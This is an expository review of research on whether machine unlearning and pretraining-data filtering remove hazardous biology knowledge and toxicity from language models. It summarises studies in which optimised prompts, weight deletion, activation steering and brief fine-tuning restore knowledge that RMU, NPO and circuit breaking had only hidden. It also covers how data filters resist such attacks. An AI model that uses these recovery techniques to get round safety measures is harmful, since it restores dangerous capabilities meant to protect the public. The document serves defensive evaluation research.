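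Suppose a toxic value vector has the key (3, −2) and the incoming activation is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the block adds the toxic vector. If earlier layers shift the activation slightly, to (0.8, 1.2), the dot product becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and the block adds nothing, although the toxic vector is unchanged.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them. They suspect that the training's penalty for drifting from the original model favours small changes spread over many layers. They restored the toxicity score to 0.458 by directly editing a few of the model's weights.

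The experiment tested one small model and one training method, and it relied on editing weights by hand, which requires already knowing where to look. It therefore doesn't show how much retraining would bring the toxicity back. For this model, it does answer the question Gehman and colleagues asked in 2020, which was whether further training could make a model forget toxic text. But it came four years later, so it can't count as an early warning from the first wave of detoxification research.

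### How much hazardous knowledge came back without retraining?

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning has the same flaw. They attacked a public version of Zephyr-7B already treated with RMU and two versions they trained themselves. They trained one with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method related to gradient ascent that makes unwanted answers less likely, and the other with DPO to refuse questions about the same hazardous subjects. The refusing model served as a baseline because unlearning was supposed to protect better than refusal does.

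The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in percent. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Specially optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Altering activations while the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

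None of these interventions trained the model on biology, so any knowledge that reappeared must have been in the parameters all along, apart from any hints in the optimised text. Altering the activations fully restored the RMU model's accuracy, so RMU had bypassed rather than removed nearly all the knowledge that this test measures. NPO kept more of its protection, but it had also done more damage to general ability, lowering the MMLU score from the original model's 58.1% to 52.1%.

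Łucki and colleagues found the optimised text by running an automated search on six questions, then tested it on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU resisted the standard version of this search. It succeeded once Łucki and colleagues adapted it to unlearning, so the earlier failure was due more to a weak attack than to missing knowledge.

RMU had also passed a different kind of check. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the activations between layers, they got at most 31.8% from the RMU model. Li and colleagues had likewise found almost nothing there with a classifier. These checks can detect only what the model has already computed from its parameters, and RMU disrupts that computation. A clean result can therefore be misleading, as the full recovery in the last row of the table shows.

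A model can recover its benchmark score without becoming a useful assistant again. With some optimised texts the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that raised its score the most didn't always make it coherent. At least during development, the interventions also required access to the model's parameters, which a company's ordinary customers don't have.

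Prompting recovered less of the removed material in a broader comparison. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways, five of which changed only the input. The best of those five raised accuracy from 26% to 34% for the RMU model and from 26% to 28% for a model trained with circuit breaking.

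The models and the effort put into the attacks both differed from those of Łucki and colleagues, who had designed their attacks specifically to defeat unlearning. A developer whose few prompt attacks failed therefore has little reason to expect that a more determined attacker would also fail.

Łucki and colleagues call this kind of hiding "a known flaw of safety training" and cite Lee's work on toxicity, so they are clearly interpreting their hazardous-knowledge results through a finding about detoxification. They also cite an earlier warning about bypassing, which concerned gender bias rather than toxic text. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg reported that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, covered up the bias without removing it.

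### How much came back after a little training?

Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo RMU, which was not very surprising, since those documents contain the removed material. Later researchers tried to recover the knowledge with much less text, or with text that didn't contain the answers.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on ten passages from the biology retain set. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for the refusal-trained model. RMU regained about 92% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 66% for NPO and 80% for the refusal-trained model. With 1,000 passages, all three recovered completely.

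The retain set consists of related areas of biology, so Łucki and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the passages as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. But ten passages of general biology can't contain the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. On this evidence, RMU was easier to reverse than the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used public information. They took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects and had GPT write paragraphs of general background from them. They checked that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any question in the test. They then fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on this text and asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10:

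| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained text | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

Unlearning in these models had changed only a small set of added parameters, which Hu and colleagues found made it especially easy to reverse. But even when gradient ascent could change every parameter during unlearning, further training raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2, compared with 5.92 for the original model.

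Free-form answers make this test more realistic than multiple choice, but the scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned. Unlearned models often wrote gibberish, and almost any further training might make them fluent again. GPT-4 could then give higher marks to a relevant, well-written answer even if some of its facts were wrong.

Hu and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an experiment with first names. They trained a model to memorise lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the beginnings of the lists, which stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After enough of this training, the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again.

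How well this worked depended on how strongly the model had associated the two names. When the original lists repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of tests after the longest retraining. The rate was 97% for five repetitions, 23% for three and 0% for one. The content of the new text also mattered: in a related comparison, English text that ended with "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while women's names restored it in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%.

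This suggests how training on public text could restore hazardous knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Retraining a model on a virus's ordinary properties may also strengthen its recall of facts that appeared beside them in the original training data. Unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forget set, but it can leave the associations between those tokens in place.

RMU was a partial exception. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice accuracy, but they couldn't get it to effectively complete sentences about the unlearned material. A score in one format therefore isn't enough to show that the knowledge has returned in other formats or that it has gone.

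Che and colleagues made the widest comparison, using five attacks on the input and six "tampering attacks" that altered the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although no run used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the best version of some of the methods, including ELM (another unlearning method) and TAR (which trains a model specifically to resist tampering). MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

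| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other four methods ended up between 64% and 67% after tampering. A single training step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

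Circuit breaking scored highest on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, at 0.96 out of 1, and it also resisted prompts well. But tampering recovered 40 of the 44 points that circuit breaking had removed, so neither result was a good guide to how well it would resist retraining.

TAR resisted the attacks much better, but this was no great achievement because the model often struggled to write fluent text, as its MT-Bench score shows. None of the methods that left the model useful kept accuracy below 57% under the strongest attack. All these models came from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so others might respond differently.

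### How can a test tell old facts from new ones?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained a model on some facts and tested it on others to distinguish facts it had kept from facts it had just been taught.

They started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a model had learned this date and then unlearned it. If unlearning truly removes the date, nobody could tell from the final parameters which of the two years the model had originally learned. In symbols,

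I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the parameters before unlearning and U(θ) for those afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that a model can't guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment:

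1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Suppose the retraining set includes the year of a treaty and the test question is about the year of an earthquake. Nobody can work out the second date from the first. If the retrained model gets the earthquake right, that date must have survived unlearning, and retraining only undid whatever was stopping the model from producing it.

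Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Besides the historical dates, they used MMLU questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that overlapped. They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

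For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method and dataset, as long as unlearning had done little damage to retained knowledge. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is 79% of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to the original score. But a model that had lost everything would have a recovery rate of only 42% in this example, so the main result stands.

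More aggressive unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of what it was supposed to forget, so that information had survived the unlearning.

They also checked the experiment with invented birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored no more than 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining didn't teach the missing dates. They then built a model in which the dates were certain to survive unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the method can detect facts that unlearning has hidden.

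The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays. When the model had learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate after unlearning was below 35% for two of the three methods. If the original model knew nearly all the dates, that is barely above the 31.2% scored by a model that had never seen them, so these two methods may have erased the birthdays. The third method, RMU, did not, and its recovery rate was still high.

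Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This explanation is tentative because they had only one dataset of this kind. Benchmarks such as TOFU use invented facts that a model must first learn through fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, a method could do well on TOFU and still fail on virology that a model learned from thousands of documents during pretraining.

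The experiment can't prove that a fact is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining the model on some of the facts might not reveal the rest. The experiment also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about one another.

### Does recovery prove that the knowledge was still there?

Recovery after heavy retraining doesn't show that the removed material was still in the model. Feng and colleagues object that some tests reteach the model, which weakens any result that depends on long training with text from the forget set.

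The objection is much weaker against the smaller, better controlled tests. Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's accuracy without any training, and Deeb and Roger recovered facts that their training text didn't contain. Che and colleagues used biology papers for some of their attacks, including papers from the forget set, so their models may have learned a few new facts. But a single training step leaves little opportunity to learn a subject. Together, these results make bypassing by far the best explanation for RMU and several of its competitors.

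A model might also lose the facts but keep enough related knowledge to work them out again quickly. This can't explain the recovery of arbitrary dates, but it could explain some of the recovery in biology. The distinction would make little difference to preventing misuse, because an attacker could exploit the related knowledge as easily as a hidden fact.

How much proof a developer needs depends on the threat. If the concern is people coming across abuse by accident, the right test is how the model behaves by default and with ordinary prompts. A bypass that holds up in normal use may then be enough. By that standard, the 41% for Welbl's filtered model matters less than the 17% it scored with harmless prompts.

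Someone who deliberately seeks hazardous knowledge from a closed model will try unusual prompts, and a developer can't test them all. Retraining the model can help the developer test it, even if customers have no access to the parameters. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. So if fine-tuning fails to bring the knowledge back, prompts will probably fail too. But when fine-tuning does bring it back, every prompt that users try may still fail.

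Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, or a closed model if its parameters leak or the company lets customers fine-tune it. An attacker can use the removed knowledge whether retraining recovers it or teaches it again, so that distinction matters much less than how much text, computing power and expertise the attacker needs.

The amount of training an unlearned model needs to recover the removed knowledge means little without a comparison. If it needs ten passages to relearn biology, and a model that never learned the subject needs many thousands, then unlearning has given almost no protection. If both need about the same amount, unlearning has worked as well as removal can. Deeb and Roger point out that earlier tests of relearning speed lacked a reliable baseline of this kind. A model trained from the start without the hazardous documents could provide one.

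## Does filtering the pretraining data prevent recovery?

In the 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering the pretraining data made hazardous knowledge much harder to recover than unlearning did, but not impossible. An attacker can still train a filtered model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

Researchers turned to filtering because most unlearning methods had hidden knowledge in the parameters instead of removing it. A model that never reads the relevant documents should learn little of what they contain. Filtering also produces a model close to the retrained one that unlearning tries to approximate. But a developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and changing that decision later means retraining, which costs far more than fine-tuning.

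Ngo's and Welbl's teams had already filtered toxic text from pretraining data in 2021. The case that hazardous-knowledge filtering descends from detoxification research is stronger than it was for RMU, because the technique is the same and O'Brien and colleagues cite both teams' papers. They do so mostly to warn that filtering is expensive, can lower the quality of the data and can reproduce cultural bias. But Welbl's team tested its filtered models only with prompts, so the work on toxicity provided little evidence about whether the effects of filtering would survive retraining.

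### How did O'Brien and colleagues filter out biology?

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, had a higher share of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-answering examples. They trained one model on unfiltered data for comparison.

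The full filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for the 6,178 blocklist terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data, which cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
2. A classifier, fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, scored the remaining documents for the unwanted biology. The filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

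The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

The blocklist was crude. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test set was relevant, far more than on the web, so the blocklist probably made many more false alarms in practice. Its terms include "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which also appear in ordinary medical writing. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the blocklist and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Judged by this two-stage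 filter, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The WMDP column uses the version of the biology test in which the model never sees the four answers together. Guessing on this version scores 25%.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
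| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 |

All three filtered models scored close to chance on hazardous biology, and their general scores barely fell. But the model trained with the weak filter gained seven points on LAMBADA, and knowing less virology is very unlikely to be the reason. The gain suggests that small changes to the training data can move general scores by several points, so the table might not reveal a modest loss of general ability.

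The evidence on side effects is also incomplete. To check whether the models kept their knowledge of harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions but left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering does less damage than RMU to knowledge of introductory virology, one of the areas RMU damaged most.

Even the most thorough filtering used only 0.83% as much computation as training a model, which took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

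### Could fine-tuning restore the knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on the WMDP biology forget set, going through its 24,453 papers twice for a total of 305 million tokens. By comparison, Che and colleagues had undone most unlearning methods within 16 steps. The forget set was also well suited to the attack, because it includes papers that the WMDP question writers used as sources.

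The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for the full 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over unfiltered models protected with circuit breaking. Before the attack, the two defences had looked about equally good, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the model couldn't see the options.

A second experiment gives better evidence about why filtering lasted longer. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. General encyclopaedia text is very unlikely to have taught a model specialised virology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge in their parameters, while the filtered models had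 no such knowledge to revive. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

Filtering did worse against one attack, in which the researchers altered the models' activations directly. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far. The same attack failed when the models couldn't see the options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology. This is plausible because WMDP has known shortcuts.

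A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. It scored just 11 points above chance on the test without visible options, because the researchers had trained their models only until they could answer about half of the standard questions. The experiment therefore can't show how well a filter would work on a model that knows much more biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the annealing data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the forget set, one with names and numbers changed in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice, and one with much of the content replaced by school-level cell biology. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that this text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit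 weaknesses in the questions. Overwriting facts, which Eldan and Russinovich had tried with Harry Potter, therefore proved difficult for biology even with a capable model writing the replacements.

### What if the prompt contains the information?

Filtering removes facts but leaves a model able to read. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and asked Claude to write a multiple-choice question about each one that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

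Filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking answered badly even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses, and combining them also gave better protection against prompts with worked examples and against altered activations.

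No defence the researchers tested, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, worked when they first fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking and the abstract provides what the filter removed.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without a model. That argument is good when the attacker needs a single fact, but weaker when the attacker needs help combining and understanding dozens of papers. Questions about one abstract don't test that kind of help.

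The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could train a single filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for approved users, so it would not have to maintain a separate unrestricted model for virologists.

### Is 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens as not very much in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text their models saw in training. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

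O'Brien's team thinks good data may be harder to get than computing power, and suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to get it. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions, but that included writing the test, and the forget set consists of papers already listed in PubMed, a public database. The argument is stronger for genuinely dangerous instructions, which are harder to find. Even then, O'Brien's team acknowledges that how the effort of collecting such data relates to its value to an attacker is poorly understood.

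Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied a case in which the filtered-out data is easy to get. Protein language models learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as ordinary language models predict words. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, which made them worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions of others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in pretraining. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79.

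Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100. They assume that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would fully restore the knowledge, but O'Brien's team reports that its models resisted that many. The computing cost would probably still be small if full recovery took ten times as long.

Filtering looks less effective in experiments on medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. They compared deleting whole medical documents with replacing only the medical tokens inside documents. After document deletion, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computing power. After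 token replacement, it did only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

The gain in resistance to fine-tuning was smaller. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, although undoing token removal took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a similar set-up with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their largest document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien's models had resisted about 3,000 times as much text.

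These results aren't directly comparable, because the medical experiments measured loss on research papers, while O'Brien's team tested models on specific facts. A model can lower its loss by learning the vocabulary and format of medical papers without learning many facts. The unfiltered models had trained on educational web pages, so they weren't specialized in research papers either, and a filtered model could match them quickly. The medical models were also smaller, and general medicine may be easier to learn from the biology that remained in their training data.

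| Experiment | Removed subject | Largest model | Fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology close to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times as much as RMU for document filtering, 13 times for token removal |
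| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |

None of the 2026 experiments in the table replicates O'Brien's result at a larger scale. Rathi and Radford found that filtering creates a bigger gap as models grow. So did Maiwald and colleagues, who cite Roland and colleagues as having found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. But Glarou and Jaggi found that the gap document filtering created on medical questions stayed about the same size.

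The evidence on how model size affects recovery is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover what was filtered out, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. So it would be risky to assume that filtering is harder to undo in much larger commercial models.

### Distillation, suppression and removable parameters

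Other researchers have tried to keep knowledge out of the final model without relying only on deleting documents. One way is distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first applied RMU or another unlearning method to the teacher, then distilled it into a student that started with random parameters. The training data was Korean and English text in one experiment and arithmetic and English text in another.

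The student can match a model trained only on harmless data, according to Rathi and Radford. This is probably because knowledge that is bypassed rather than erased stays in the teacher's parameters but doesn't affect its outputs, which gives the student little to copy. The evidence is limited, though. O'Brien and colleagues note that these models had at most 500 million parameters and were tested against no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning. Repairing a finished model by distillation also takes a lot of compute, because the student trained for as many steps as the original pretraining.

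A developer could instead direct unwanted knowledge into parameters that are easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The method steered what the model learned from 20 chosen tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", into a small group of units in the first eight layers. The researchers then removed those units. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on the WMDP biology forget set and 0.032 higher on general text. These are perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%, so the method was selective, but the model could still predict much of the unwanted text.

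*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a later version called Selective Gradient Masking. When the researchers used it to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, it balanced forgetting and retained ability better than filtering did. It also worked well when documents were mislabelled and resisted fine-tuning, but training took more computation. Maiwald and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can produce two models from a single training run, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

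Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent, one of the oldest unlearning methods. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made their model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. At 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up with the unfiltered model from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. Loss on general text rose by only 0.01, but the model lost more ability in biology than with filtering alone. Recovery took about 20 times as much fine-tuning, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

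### What do developers say about their own filters?

Several large developers filter their pretraining data, but outsiders know little about how well it works. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, how they found it or how they checked the result. In 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

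In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a filtering experiment in which they trained classifiers to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford describe the resulting filter as effective and robust. Maiwald and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that filtering can be selective, but not that it resists fine-tuning. An experiment doesn't show which filter a company used for the models it sells.

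Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues note that other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes its developers had excluded.

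### Why did toxicity filtering discard so much more?

Welbl's strictest toxicity filter discarded 78% of documents, while O'Brien's strong filter discarded 8.42%. This difference doesn't mean toxicity is nine times as common on the web as hazardous biology. The toxicity filter also damaged general ability far more, as the model's LAMBADA score showed.

Welbl's filter used a very low toxicity score, 0.05, as its threshold, while O'Brien's used a count of specialist terms. The corpora also differed, since Welbl's excluded pages with listed slurs even before filtering.

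The figures are much closer at a classifier threshold of 0.5. About 0.6% of Welbl's documents scored at least that high for toxicity, and O'Brien and colleagues removed 0.94% of theirs for biology. The two classifiers' scores aren't exactly equivalent, but on this evidence clear examples of either target are rare.

The larger difference is how hard it is to separate the unwanted text from everything else. A search for two specialist terms was enough to clear more than 90% of the web documents in O'Brien's corpus as harmless, because few people write about reverse genetics without using its vocabulary. But people can insult each other in ordinary words on any subject, so a filter strict enough to catch nearly all rudeness must also discard a lot of harmless text.

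Hazardous knowledge isn't confined to documents about hazardous topics. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. A filter that judges whole documents could similarly miss hazardous facts that take up a sentence or two in a text about something else.

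## Does the comparison fail because toxicity is a style and hazardous knowledge is a body of facts?

The comparison fails only in part. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, but it needs a source for a specialised fact. This difference probably explains why filtering has worked better against hazardous biology than against harmful behaviour, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Also, neither toxicity nor hazardous knowledge is purely a style or purely a set of facts.

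### Propensities and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the distinction to reconcile their results with those of two other teams. Their biology filter had held up against long retraining, but when the other teams compared models trained with and without toxic or otherwise harmful text, those trained without it were sometimes easier to misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the result depends on what the filter targets. They suggest that scientific knowledge requires precise information, which comes from a small share of the training documents, while a propensity, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, does not. If so, filtering can durably keep out the knowledge but not the propensity.

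This objection is plausible. A model that was never trained on an insult about cooking can still write one, because it has learned the words "soup" and "dishwater" and that cooks care what people think of their food. But it can't derive gallium's melting point, about 30°C, from general vocabulary.

By the same reasoning, an attacker should need less text to restore a style than a body of facts. Solaiman and Dennison needed only 80 short samples to shift GPT-3's style, but teaching a model 1,000 unrelated dates takes at least 1,000 statements, because learning one date doesn't help with the others. If toxicity is mostly a propensity, a few examples should bring it back even in a model trained on clean text.

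### Did removing harmful text make models less safe?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a strict filter can backfire. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, all the models refused almost all harmful requests.

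The differences appeared after some innocent fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which weakened the refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 as well | 25.1% |
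| With moral lessons based on the same material as well | 20.0% |

The rewritten versions kept the information and added context. In one, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to encounter harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

The last three rows support this better than the second does. The paper gives only one figure for each dataset, and a five-point rise could be partly due to chance differences between training runs. Keeping only the safest text also removes harmless facts and varied writing, as the researchers acknowledge. The later improvements are larger, but they came from adding examples of good behaviour, so they don't show that exposure to harmful text is useful in itself.

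The team reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by labelling harmful text instead of hiding it. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the trained model generates text, a program checks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the marker. Adding the markers only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. As with Quark's labels, the model still learns from the harmful text, and anyone who downloads it can run it without the program.

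These percentages measure willingness to help, which is only half of what makes a hazardous answer dangerous. The other half is whether the answer is right:

chance of a useful harmful answer = chance of complying × chance of being correct when complying

Suppose the unfiltered model complies 38.8% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. It then gives a useful answer to about 23% of requests. If a filter raises compliance to 43.8% but lowers accuracy to 10%, the share of useful answers falls to about 4%. The accuracy figures are invented, but they show how a filter could make a model more compliant and still much less useful to an attacker. Toxicity has no comparable second factor, because an insult doesn't have to be correct to be toxic.

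O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini's models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They tried several attacks and measured the results with 250 harmful requests. When they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful answers over 1,218 steps, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable than the ordinary one to prompts filled with examples of harmful compliance.

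Both results fit the prediction that a few examples can restore a propensity. Circuit breaking worked in these tests, but in the biology experiments even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid it. So different defences may suit propensities and knowledge.

But the tests provide little evidence about toxicity itself, because they measured responses to harmful requests, not how often the models wrote abuse. Some of those requests also require knowledge, and the grades depended on whether an answer was correct as well as whether the model tried to help. O'Brien's team warns against assuming that the findings extend to large models.

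### Why would toxic training data make a model easier to detoxify?

The other conflicting result came from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Li from the lead author of the WMDP paper), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added toxic text to the training data and found that the resulting models were easier to detoxify.

Their explanation is about how models store features. A model can represent a feature, such as toxicity or slang, as a direction in its activations. It usually has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, and steering the model along one of them disturbs the others. The researchers define the entanglement of feature *i* as

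E_i = max |**v**_i · **v**_j| over all other features *j*

where **v**_i and **v**_j are directions of length 1. This is the largest absolute cosine between the feature's direction and any other feature's. It measures shared features, not shared documents.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three features, with toxicity at (1, 0), slang at (0.8, 0.6) and medicine at (0, 1). Toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with slang and 0 with medicine, so its entanglement is 0.8. Subtracting one unit of toxicity also lowers the slang reading by 0.8, which makes the model worse at slang.

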